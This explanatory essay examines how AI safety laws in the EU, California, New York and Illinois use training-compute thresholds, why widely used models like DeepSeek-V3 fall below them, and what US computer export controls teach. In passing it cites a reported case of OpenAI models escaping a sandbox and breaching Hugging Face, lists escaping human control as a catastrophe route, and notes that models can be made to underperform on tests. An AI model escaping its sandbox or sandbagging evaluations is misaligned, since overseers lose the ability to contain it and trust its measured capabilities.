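# When widely used AI models fall outside the tier that safety rules were written for

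## How AI safety rules sort models into tiers

Several governments now regulate AI models in tiers, each with its own set of duties. In the laws described here, the strictest tier covers the models that took the most computation to train. American state laws call these "frontier models", and the European Union's AI Act calls them general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Companies that develop them must examine whether the models could contribute to a disaster, disclose some of what they find and report serious incidents to the authorities. The line between this tier and the one below it is 10^25 arithmetic operations in the EU and 10^26, ten times as many, in California, New York and Illinois.

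Developers of models below the threshold normally have none of those duties, regardless of what the models can do or how many people use them. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 as an open-weight language model, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters, and people in many countries adopted it. Training it took about a third of the computation at which the EU's strictest duties begin, and about a thirtieth of the American threshold.

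### Training compute and how to estimate it

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single calculation on numbers with decimals. The total is easy to confuse with operations per second, which engineers use to rate chips. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, likens the total to the distance a car has traveled, as opposed to its speed.

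The usual estimate is a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Tokens are the word fragments that developers split text into before feeding it to the model. To make its prediction for each token, the model performs roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working back from the error to find how each parameter should change takes about four more, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

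DeepSeek's technical report gives V3 a total of 671 billion parameters, but the model consists of many specialized parts, and only 37 billion parameters are active for any one token. Those are the ones that count. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the sum is:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A conventional model that used all 671 billion parameters on the same text would have needed about 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, six times the EU threshold. DeepSeek's model stayed below the threshold because its design uses only some of its parameters at a time, even though the model and its training text were both large.

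The formula covers only the main training run, and there is no agreed standard for what else to include. Most published estimates count only that run, according to the article on compute thresholds, while the AI Act also counts later fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and the computing used to generate artificial training data. For V3 to reach the EU line, these additions would have to total twice the compute of the main run, which is unlikely because fine-tuning and similar steps usually take far less compute than the main run. Developers can also calculate the total from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved.

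### Why lawmakers chose it

Before a model exists, nobody can directly measure how dangerous it will be. Training compute is easy to measure and serves as a proxy for that danger.

The argument for sorting models by training compute starts from scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's errors in predicting unseen text fall smoothly as developers increase compute, data and parameters. Useful or dangerous abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped well above chance. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* concludes that compute is a reasonable basis for estimating a model's capabilities and risk but cannot give a full picture.

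The other reasons for using training compute are practical. A company wants to know whether a law applies before it spends the money, and it can calculate training compute in advance, whereas a test of abilities needs a finished model. Compute is also a number, which avoids arguments about the meaning of "advanced", and outsiders can check it afterwards. Because large amounts of compute cost millions of dollars, a high threshold leaves out universities and small firms without a special exemption. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that compute combines model size and quantity of data in one figure, so one threshold can replace two. They also call it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and leave room for a change of approach.

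President Biden put the first such threshold into effect in October 2023, in an executive order that required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office, but the state laws use the same number.

The article on compute thresholds supports the line, but as a filter that triggers a closer look and with some way of updating it, because compute does not track every risk and better methods keep reducing the amount that a given ability requires. The EU comes closer to this advice than the American states do. A model that crosses the EU line is presumed to belong in the tier, though its provider can contest this, and the Commission can also place a model in the tier by designation even if it did not cross the line. In the three states the number is part of the definition, so a model trained with 0.9 × 10^26 operations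 is not a frontier model, however well it scores on any test.

None of the thresholds counts inference compute, the computing a model uses when it answers or acts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) makes this point about the EU law and the revoked federal order. The state laws also exclude it, because their definitions list only the original training run, fine-tuning and other modifications.

### The laws now on the books

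The AI Act sets two thresholds for training compute. A model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP that can generate language, or pictures or video from text, normally counts as a general-purpose model. Its provider (the company that puts it on the market) must keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The figure is only an indication. In the European Commission's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP doesn't count if it can only transcribe speech, while a model below the threshold does if it turns out to be broadly capable. The Commission chose 10^23 as typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large amount of data (by the formula, about 17 trillion tokens). It had proposed another value in its public consultation but dropped it, explaining that the examples under 10^23 were research models from academic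 groups and non-profits.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Its provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. These duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

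California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, sorts companies by training compute and revenue, according to the copy of the statute archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates also had revenues of more than $500 million in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer, and most of the law's obligations fall on this group. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarize their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model. The statute defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon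 of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping control.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally had a wider reach. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 identified large developers by their spending on compute, with a cutoff of $100 million. It also covered distillation, in which a developer uses a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* puts the trigger for such models at $5 million in compute costs. Hochul wrote in a memorandum that the bill's broad obligations came "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced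 the act's central article. They replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The new definition of a frontier model, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, does not mention distillation. This omission reduces the act's coverage, because distillation is one way to get a capable model with little compute.

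Illinois followed with SB 315. The governor signed it on July 6, 2026, and its main novelty is a yearly audit by an independent outsider (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The definitions in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* closely follow California's. All three laws apply to developers based elsewhere if people in the state can use their models. They cover few models, though. In its note on the Illinois act, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the law firm Crowell & Moring says "only a handful" are above 10^26.

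| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line for the strictest tier | More than 10^25 FLOP (a presumption) | More than 10^26 operations; heaviest duties only with revenue above $500 million | Same two tests | Same two tests |
| Start | Duties August 2, 2025; enforcement August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits January 1, 2028 |
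| Model below the line | Documentation, copyright and training-data duties above about 10^23 FLOP | No duties; voluntary incident reports | No duties | No duties; voluntary incident reports |
| Older model | Until August 2, 2027 to comply, if on the market before August 2, 2025 | No exemption for age; new transparency report only after a substantial modification | As in California | As in California |
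| Fine-tuned model | Whoever modifies it normally becomes a provider after using more than a third of the original compute | The developer's own later training counts toward the total | As in California | As in California |
| Small company | No revenue test | Above the line: short transparency report, incident reports, no misleading statements | As in California; academic research at New York universities exempt | As in California |

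Few of the requirements in the table apply to DeepSeek-V3. The model is above the EU's lower threshold and below the upper one, so DeepSeek must produce the documentation, the copyright policy and the training-data summary. Because V3 came out before August 2025, the company has until August 2, 2027 to comply under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. If the license meets the conditions for free and open-source release, DeepSeek is also exempt from the documentation requirement. The three state laws require nothing of DeepSeek for V3.

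California and Illinois encourage, but do not require, frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving their models below the frontier threshold. New York's law has no such provision. The whistleblower chapter of California's SB 53 covers more models because it defines catastrophic risk by reference to any foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose model of any size. A safety employee at a frontier developer is therefore protected even when the danger comes from one of the company's models below the threshold. The chapter does not cover employees of companies that have never crossed the threshold.

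Voluntary reports on models below the frontier threshold matter because they can help legislators judge whether the threshold is in the right place. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes the law as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. If developers must report only on frontier models, most of that evidence will come from models above the threshold, and legislators will have little information about the models below it.

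The EU has a temporary form of grandfathering, which exempts systems that existed before a rule. The state definitions do not mention a model's age, so if a model above 10^26 training operations was already in service when the law took effect, the developer's framework must still cover it and the developer must still report incidents with it. But a large developer has to publish a transparency report only when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, so it never has to publish one for an old frontier model that it leaves unchanged.

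The state laws treat a fine-tuned model differently depending on who did the extra training. When a developer keeps training its own model, the added compute counts toward the total, so a model can start below the threshold and cross it after release. In California and New York, a frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, the full 10^26 operations. A company that downloads somebody else's frontier model and adapts it with a modest amount of compute does not seem to fit that description, even if the adaptation removes the safeguards. Under SB 1047, an earlier California bill, fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model.

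Under the EU rule, someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This is a presumption, and regulators judge the significance of each change case by case (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). For DeepSeek-V3, a third is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and most fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that. Even if a company used that much, the model's total training compute would be about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold for the upper tier.

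Small companies have the lightest duties. A start-up with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations and revenue below $500 million must publish a web address, a contact, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. The civil penalty clauses in California and New York name only large frontier developers, so a start-up that breaches these duties faces no fine under them. Because the revenue test applies to the company rather than the model, a young firm could train one of the most capable models in the world and stay in the lighter class until its revenue reached $500 million.

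### Laws that apply whatever the compute

A below-line model is one that falls below the line set by the rule in question, but other laws still regulate it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both state that their duties add to those in other laws. Most of those other laws apply based on what a system does and who uses it, regardless of how much computation went into it.

In the EU, the rules with the widest reach concern transparency. 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that since August 2, 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, and deepfakes have had to carry a visible label. Generated text, images and sound need a machine-readable mark, with a grace period until December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market. Shops that use cameras to read customers' emotions must put up a notice. The maximum fine is €15 million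 or 3 percent of turnover, the same as for providers of the largest models. The Act also bans some practices, and an added ban on systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent takes effect on December 2, 2026.

The heavier EU rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, would apply equally to a system built on DeepSeek-V3 and one built on the largest model. These rules are part of what should cover below-line models in Europe, but they are not yet in force. The EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, and to August 2, 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules.

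California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which are systems that sustain a human-like relationship with their users. Operators must disclose that the companion is artificial wherever a reasonable person might think it was human. They must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, every three hours, remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. Consumer protection law is broader. Federal and state bans on unfair or deceptive business practices apply to a company that misrepresents its chatbot, whichever model the chatbot uses.

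None of these laws requires anyone to check, before release, whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. That duty applies only to models above the threshold. How much its absence matters depends on whether models below the threshold can provide such help.

### The veto of SB 1047

Governor Gavin Newsom raised this problem in 2024, before any of the state laws existed. That February, state senator Scott Wiener had introduced SB 1047, which would have set a compute threshold and imposed much heavier duties than SB 53 does now. In its analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a rule requiring operators of large computer clusters to identify their customers and be able to cut off a training run. The committee also proposed outside audits starting in 2028. The legislature passed SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it.

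He argued in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models might give people "a false sense of security" about the state's control of AI. He also warned that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a 2026 article about the breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, repeats the phrase "a false sense of security."

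Defenders of SB 1047 can reply that Newsom judged it by a purpose it never had, because its tier was meant only to address catastrophic risk and left biased hiring software and manipulative chatbots to other laws. California's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) likewise describes SB 1047 as a framework for the largest and most powerful systems, meant to prevent the catastrophic harms many experts had warned of.

 

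However, this reply answers only part of the objection. It addresses the complaint that the bill ignored everyday harms, but not the warning about smaller models, because the tier would have missed a catastrophe that started with a cheap model. The reply holds only as long as the most dangerous abilities stay with the models that cost the most to train, which can be tested against evidence.

The California legislature seems to have recognized this gap. An earlier version of SB 53 also covered foundation models below the compute threshold, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists their removal among the changes lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns. The same round of changes raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. As a result, the law Newsom signed in 2025 focuses on the biggest developers, much like the bill he had vetoed. The legislature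 wrote in its findings that it wanted to follow the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind them. It added, in the text that AGORA reproduces, that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that California might then need another law.

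## Why a fixed line and actual use can part ways

The California legislature expected that models behind the frontier might become dangerous later. For that to happen, or for most people to end up using models outside the strictest tier, no developer has to break a rule. A widely used system can get there by four routes:

1. Better methods: developers learn to reach the same ability with less training compute, until strong models fit below the line.
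2. Designing to the line: a developer that would otherwise have built something larger stays just under the threshold to avoid the duties.
3. Older systems: the rule exempts what existed before it, or people keep using what they already have.
4. A cheaper class: lightly regulated products cost less to make or buy, so customers move to them and that class grows.

The possible causes leave different evidence. When developers design models to stay under the line, those models cluster just below it, whereas better methods can put capable models anywhere below it. Growth of a cheaper class is the hardest to attribute to a rule, because small models cost less to run whether or not anyone regulates the large ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes companies whose small models scored well below OpenAI's GPT-4 on general tests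 but beat it in niches such as finance and coding assistance. A bank that needs only the finance model would buy it regardless of the rule. Showing that a rule caused the shift therefore requires showing that the class grew more than it would have without the rule.

For older models, the EU's grace period, which ends in August 2027, may matter less than the fact that nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Sara Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, notes that the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, are base models that suit further training. An old model can therefore remain in use inside new products. Raising the threshold can also leave widely used models outside the tier. If the EU raised its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, every model in between would immediately lose the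 presumption of systemic risk, however many people were using it.

### Better methods in numbers

Algorithmic progress is the easiest of these causes to quantify. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, to place all the models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed a simple relation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

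Here k is the gain in capability for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from comparisons within three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models of one generation share their methods and data and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. At constant capability, the logarithm of compute can therefore fall by 0.297 / 0.168 = 1.77 a year, which means the compute required falls about sixfold a year (e^1.77 ≈ 6).

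At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 after

log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.3 years

In a little over fifteen months, a developer could match a model trained with compute at the American threshold by using only as much compute as the EU threshold. After 1.9 years, matching that model would take no more compute than training DeepSeek-V3 did.

The sixfold figure is uncertain, though. An earlier study, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, looked at models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute required for a set performance halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. The time it takes to fall tenfold depends heavily on which estimate one uses:

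| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute required | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2025), most capable models | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) | 1.3 years (7 months to never) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), most efficient models | 9-fold (range 3 to 40) | 1 year (7 months to 2.1 years) |
| Ho and colleagues, models of 2012 to 2023 | 2.8-fold | 2.2 years (7 months to 6 years) |

Most of the spread in the 2025 estimates comes from k. The Llama 3.1 models alone imply a 20-fold yearly fall, which the researchers distrust. They also had to assume, perhaps wrongly, that methods improve at the same rate for small and large training runs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay that draws on work by Hans Gundlach and others, reports that the advantage of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, over its predecessor grew as developers scaled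 up. If other advances work the same way, the compute requirement falls faster near 10^26 than results from small models indicate.

Regulators might also care about a slightly different rate, which is how quickly later developers match an earlier model with less compute. The post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates this rate. A critic replied that the result rests mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which many people think used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. But the critic accepted that successors to such models do need far less. This matters for a fixed compute line because the first model to reach a dangerous ability may well be an inefficient one.

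### Why the largest developers may stay ahead

Better methods help everyone, including the companies above the line. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects. The "access effect" is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The "performance effect" is that a given budget buys more performance, so the biggest spenders move ahead again.

One illustration uses three groups: large investors in compute, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academic researchers. Each group's spending stays constant while efficiency improves. The large investors are the first to obtain a new ability, X. After the next improvement, the mid-sized companies get X too, but the large investors now have something better. Eventually individuals can train a model with X. In practice, the large investors may stay further ahead than in this illustration, because they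 have increased their spending faster than others and keep some of their technical advances secret.

Efficiency here means performance per dollar, so it includes cheaper chips as well as better methods. Cheaper chips bring more developers over a compute line, but an ability still takes the same number of operations. Better methods reduce that number, so a model can have the same ability and fall below the line. Methods also improve much faster than chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that chips improve about 1.3-fold a year, a rate at which computation would take almost nine years to become ten times cheaper.

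A rough calculation shows how large the leaders' advantage might be. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Suppose this growth continues, methods improve sixfold a year for everyone, and one developer always stops exactly at the line. Counting both compute and methods, the leaders gain 30-fold a year and this developer sixfold. Two years after the leaders cross the line, they have gained 900-fold and the developer 36-fold. The leaders reached 36-fold after about 1.05 years, so the developer is roughly eleven months behind. After four years, it is almost two years behind.

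Models below the line keep improving even as the leading models pull further ahead, so whether the performance effect makes a fixed line safe depends on the danger. Watching the leaders may be enough if regulators mainly want to learn of new dangerous abilities when they first appear. But an ability that is dangerous in anybody's hands is still dangerous in a model below the line, even if another company has a better model.

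The better model might still help with defense, for example by finding and blocking cyberattacks. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this always works, because even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. They give other exceptions. Smaller developers catch up where extra performance stops being useful, as it did years ago in reading handwritten digits. Everyone catches up at once when a company publishes a model's parameters. And some specialized models never needed much compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took.

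### Everyday harm and catastrophe

How much the use of below-line models matters also depends on the kind of harm. Suppose Model A is above the line and has a million conversations a day, ten of which do some harm, such as giving bad medical advice. Model B is below the line, and each of its conversations is only a tenth as likely to do harm, but it has 50 million a day. Of those, 50 do harm, five times as many as for Model A. A law that covered only Model A would miss most of the harm.

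If the harm is an attack with a biological weapon and only Model A is good enough to help, Model B's 50 million conversations add nothing to the risk, and a law that covers only Model A covers the right model. But this is true only as long as every less capable model falls short of what an attacker needs. If Model B's chance of helping were a tenth of Model A's, and the same share of users asked, Model B would again account for five times as much expected harm as Model A.

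For everyday harm, the share of use below the line is a good measure of how much the strictest tier misses, and the remedy is rules on what systems do and who uses them. For catastrophic misuse, heavy use of a weak model is not much evidence of danger, but a below-line model with a dangerous ability is a problem even if few people use it. The number of users matters once a model has that ability, though it may matter much less if the danger is that someone steals a model before release or that a model escapes human control.

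Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept this division. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, say that most requirements in a full set of AI laws should not depend on training compute. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, from the AI news site Transformer, concedes that the thresholds are not suited to addressing racial bias or sexual images made without consent. Hooker's objection that thresholds ignore the harms of models already in use is therefore fair against a government that has no other AI rules, but weaker in the EU, where other rules cover some of those harms. The objection could still be right about priorities. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from the AI developer whose research arm Hooker then led, warns that work on thresholds could take staff and money away from near-term risks.

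*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom requested in the month of his veto, recommends deciding what a policy is for before choosing its threshold, and mentions the number of users as an alternative to compute. A threshold based on users would suit everyday harms, but it would come too late for dangers that have to be found before release.

### The case for compute as a first filter

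Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for the compute line. They argue that compute tracks both risk and cost, is easy to measure and hard to evade, is known before training, and can be checked by outsiders. As in the law journal article, the line would serve only as a first filter, and later tests would be used to decide which safeguards each model needs.

The claim that compute tracks risk is the most important and the most disputed. The reasoning is that more compute reduces a model's errors in predicting text, fewer errors tend to mean more ability, and more ability tends to mean more risk. Heim and Koessler admit that each of these links is loose and call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Hooker argues that only the first link has solid support. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so nobody can justify 10^25 or 10^26 over some other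 number. She also cites small models that beat large ones, such as Aya 23, which has 8 billion parameters and outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On one public ranking, the best score for a model of up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years.

These comparisons are good evidence that methods improve, but weaker evidence against the filter, because they count parameters rather than operations and often set a new model against an older one. A first filter only requires that, at any given time, the most capable models are among those that took the most compute. In 2024 this looked right, and Transformer relied on it. *AI scaling*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, still says that more compute, power and data have consistently led to better performance. But GPT-5 is now a serious counterexample. It does better than GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, although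 OpenAI probably trained it with less compute, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

A fixed line and actual use may diverge partly because developers now get more out of a model after the main training run. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the compute of the main run as its example of a proxy going wrong, since reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and inference compute have both become more important. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only the main run because later training usually took about 1 percent as much compute. The EU and state laws also count later training, which now looks wiser, but they still omit inference compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that inference compute might make a model below the line as capable as models above it.

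Measuring compute causes less trouble. Hooker lists cases that the 2024 rules left open, such as products that combine several separately trained models, each of which could be below the line. These gaps are real, but the calculation is simple for an ordinary language model, and no one seriously disputes that a developer can estimate compute in advance. Another weakness of ability tests is that a company can game them by making its model underperform.

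Whether developers can evade a compute threshold is disputed. Heim and Koessler say that a developer can't cut compute without making its model less capable, as long as its methods stay the same. In his 2024 Hyperdimensional essay *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, Dean Ball replies that methods don't stay the same. Banks want to grow even though they face stricter rules as they do, whereas AI companies already want to use less compute because it costs money, and a threshold gives them another reason to.

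The relation that Ho and colleagues fitted gives a rough estimate of how much capability a developer would lose by staying under the line. A developer that planned to use 2 × 10^26 operations and stopped at half that would lose 0.168 × ln 2, or about 0.12 points of capability. They found that frontier models gained 0.55 points a year, so the loss equals about two and a half months of progress. A tenfold cut would lose about eight months. Heim and Koessler are therefore right about deep cuts, but a developer already near the line can get under it with little loss of capability. Whether it does so will depend on how burdensome the duties are.

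Developers can also game definitions. President Biden's order had a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained primarily on biological sequences. Hooker points out that a developer could avoid this threshold by keeping such sequences below half of the training data.

Outside checks rely largely on the companies that rent out computing power, which can see how much a customer uses without seeing the model. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, Ball warns that a developer could hide a large training run by splitting it among many data centers. Transformer finds it hard to imagine a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lying to the government about it. That seems right for well-known companies but is less reassuring about a hostile state.

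The last premise, that compute tracks cost, is true at any one time but weakens as chips improve. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million and 10^25 about $7 million. As prices fall, a fixed line covers more models every year, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects this growth to 2028. Ball sees a dilemma for governments. If they raise the line, it covers only the largest companies while others reach the same abilities below it. If they leave it alone, it eventually covers much of the industry. Heim and Koessler acknowledge the same conflict, since better methods are a reason to lower the line, to keep up with a given ability, and also a reason to raise it, to spare smaller developers.

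I don't think using the line as a first filter solves this dilemma, because a filter can correct only one kind of mistake. If a harmless model is above the line, tests can show that it is harmless and the regulator can relax its demands. But the developer of a dangerous model below the line has no duty to run the test that would reveal the danger. Heim and Koessler suggest a safety margin of about a factor of ten to allow for later improvements to finished models. If all methods together improve sixfold a year, that margin lasts 1.3 years.

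Ball grants that thresholds are "a perfectly reasonable approximation" for the models the largest companies will train over a couple of years, so the disagreement is mostly about how long a fixed number stays useful. Evidence can help settle that. Tests of cheaper and older models show whether dangerous abilities have reached models below the line, and developers' compute figures for their 2026 models show whether the most capable ones are still above it. The history of other regulated products shows how readily manufacturers design products around a threshold. It is much harder to test how likely dangerous abilities are to lead to catastrophe, because there have been no AI catastrophes on the scale these laws describe.

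## Export controls on computers and AI chips

American export controls provide the longest record of regulation by computing threshold. Since the 1980s, the US government has required companies to get a license to sell computers above a set performance level abroad, and in 2022 it did the same for AI chips. Computers improved quickly, as AI models do now, so each level went out of date, and officials documented in detail how they tried to keep up. The chip rules also show how a company can design products to stay under a threshold, as Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, did several times.

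### A threshold that desktop computers passed

Until the mid-1980s the United States controlled the sale of nearly all computers to communist countries. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, attributes the end of this policy to personal computers. Factories around the world were making millions of them, nobody could track where they went, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted controls on the first models. Supercomputers stayed under control. Under a 1984 agreement, the United States and Japan restricted the ten or so fastest machines, which they listed by name. Manufacturers found the unpublished terms arbitrary, and in 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a performance threshold of 195 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second).

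MTOPS stands for millions of theoretical operations per second. Officials calculated a machine's rating from its design, counting floating-point and other operations and adjusting for the length of the numbers it handled. The rating is a speed, unlike training compute, but a company can work out either from technical specifications. A high rating meant that a machine could in principle do arithmetic quickly, but it did not show how well the machine would run a particular program.

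In the early 1990s, exporters needed an ordinary license for computers above 12.5 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Computers at or above 195 MTOPS counted as supercomputers, and a buyer might have to accept round-the-clock surveillance and checks of the computer's activity records.

Ordinary products soon passed both levels. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998) reports that by 1993 the 195 level was restricting makers of workstations, the powerful desktop machines that engineers use. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics that year, an employee complained to him that the company's workstations now exceeded that level. By August 1998 factories were producing millions of chips rated at about 500 MTOPS, each about forty times the lower level. The chip figures come from the testimony of William Reinsch, the Commerce Department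 official in charge of export controls, in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999).

As early as 1991, an appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete and suggested some form of indexing. The Clinton administration instead negotiated another fixed threshold with Japan. It wanted 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan would agree only to 1,500. That threshold took effect in February 1994, 32 months after the two countries had settled on 195.

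### The two-bound test

The new level was under pressure within a year, and the government asked Goodman and colleagues to work out where it should be. They first asked whether any workable level existed. They argued that export controls on computers make sense only if three things are true: some uses that matter greatly to national security need fast computers, hostile or unreliable countries have the skill to pursue those uses, and governments can control who gets the machines.

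The test turns these premises into two numbers. The lower bound, L, is the performance below which governments can no longer control who gets a computer. The upper bound, U, is the performance required by the least demanding of the feared uses above L. A control level T has to lie between them:

L < T < U

To find L, the researchers looked at what Russia, China and India could build for themselves and which commercial machines had become impossible to track. A computer is hard to track if it is small, sells in large numbers through many dealers and lets its owner add processors later. They allowed up to two years after a product's launch for its market to reach that point. They put L at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995.

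To estimate U, they interviewed people who ran military programs and used Defense Department data on about 700 applications. One group of uses, in weapons research and development, started at about 7,000 MTOPS. Another, in military operations, started at about 10,000 and included detailed weather forecasting, battlefield surveillance and defense against anti-ship missiles. In 1995, then, the government could set T anywhere between about 5,000 and 7,000, depending on how cautious it wanted to be.

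The study expected this window to move as L rose, reaching 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and exceeding 16,000 before 2000. At 7,500, the government would no longer be able to control the computing needed for weapons research. U would then rise to 10,000, the level needed for the military operations, and the new window would run from 7,500 to 10,000. At 16,000, L would exceed the level those operations needed too. Controls would then make sense only if some more demanding use remained; otherwise, no workable level would exist. Goodman and colleagues suspected that most military uses were already possible on machines nobody could control, or would be by the end of the decade. They recommended recalculating both bounds at least once a year.

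A government that follows this test raises its control threshold because it can no longer enforce the old one. The computers it stops controlling are still just as useful for designing weapons, so a higher threshold does not mean that the government has judged everything below it to be safe.

### Country tiers and the revisions

Clinton announced a new policy in October 1995 that took effect in January 1996. It sorted countries, rather than machines, into four tiers. Tier 1 covered close allies such as Japan and most of Western Europe, which could buy any computer without a license. Tier 2 covered most of Latin America and Africa and parts of Asia, including South Korea. Tier 3 covered countries that worried officials more, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan, and had separate levels for civilian and military buyers. Tier 4 effectively banned exports to states such as Iran and North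 Korea.

The table gives the levels, in MTOPS, above which an exporter needed a license. The first two rows show the definition of a supercomputer, which applied before the tiers existed.

| Date | Tier 2 | Tier 3, civilian buyers | Tier 3, military buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | 195 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| August 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 | 2,000 (6,500 from January 2000) |
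| Announced February 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| October 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
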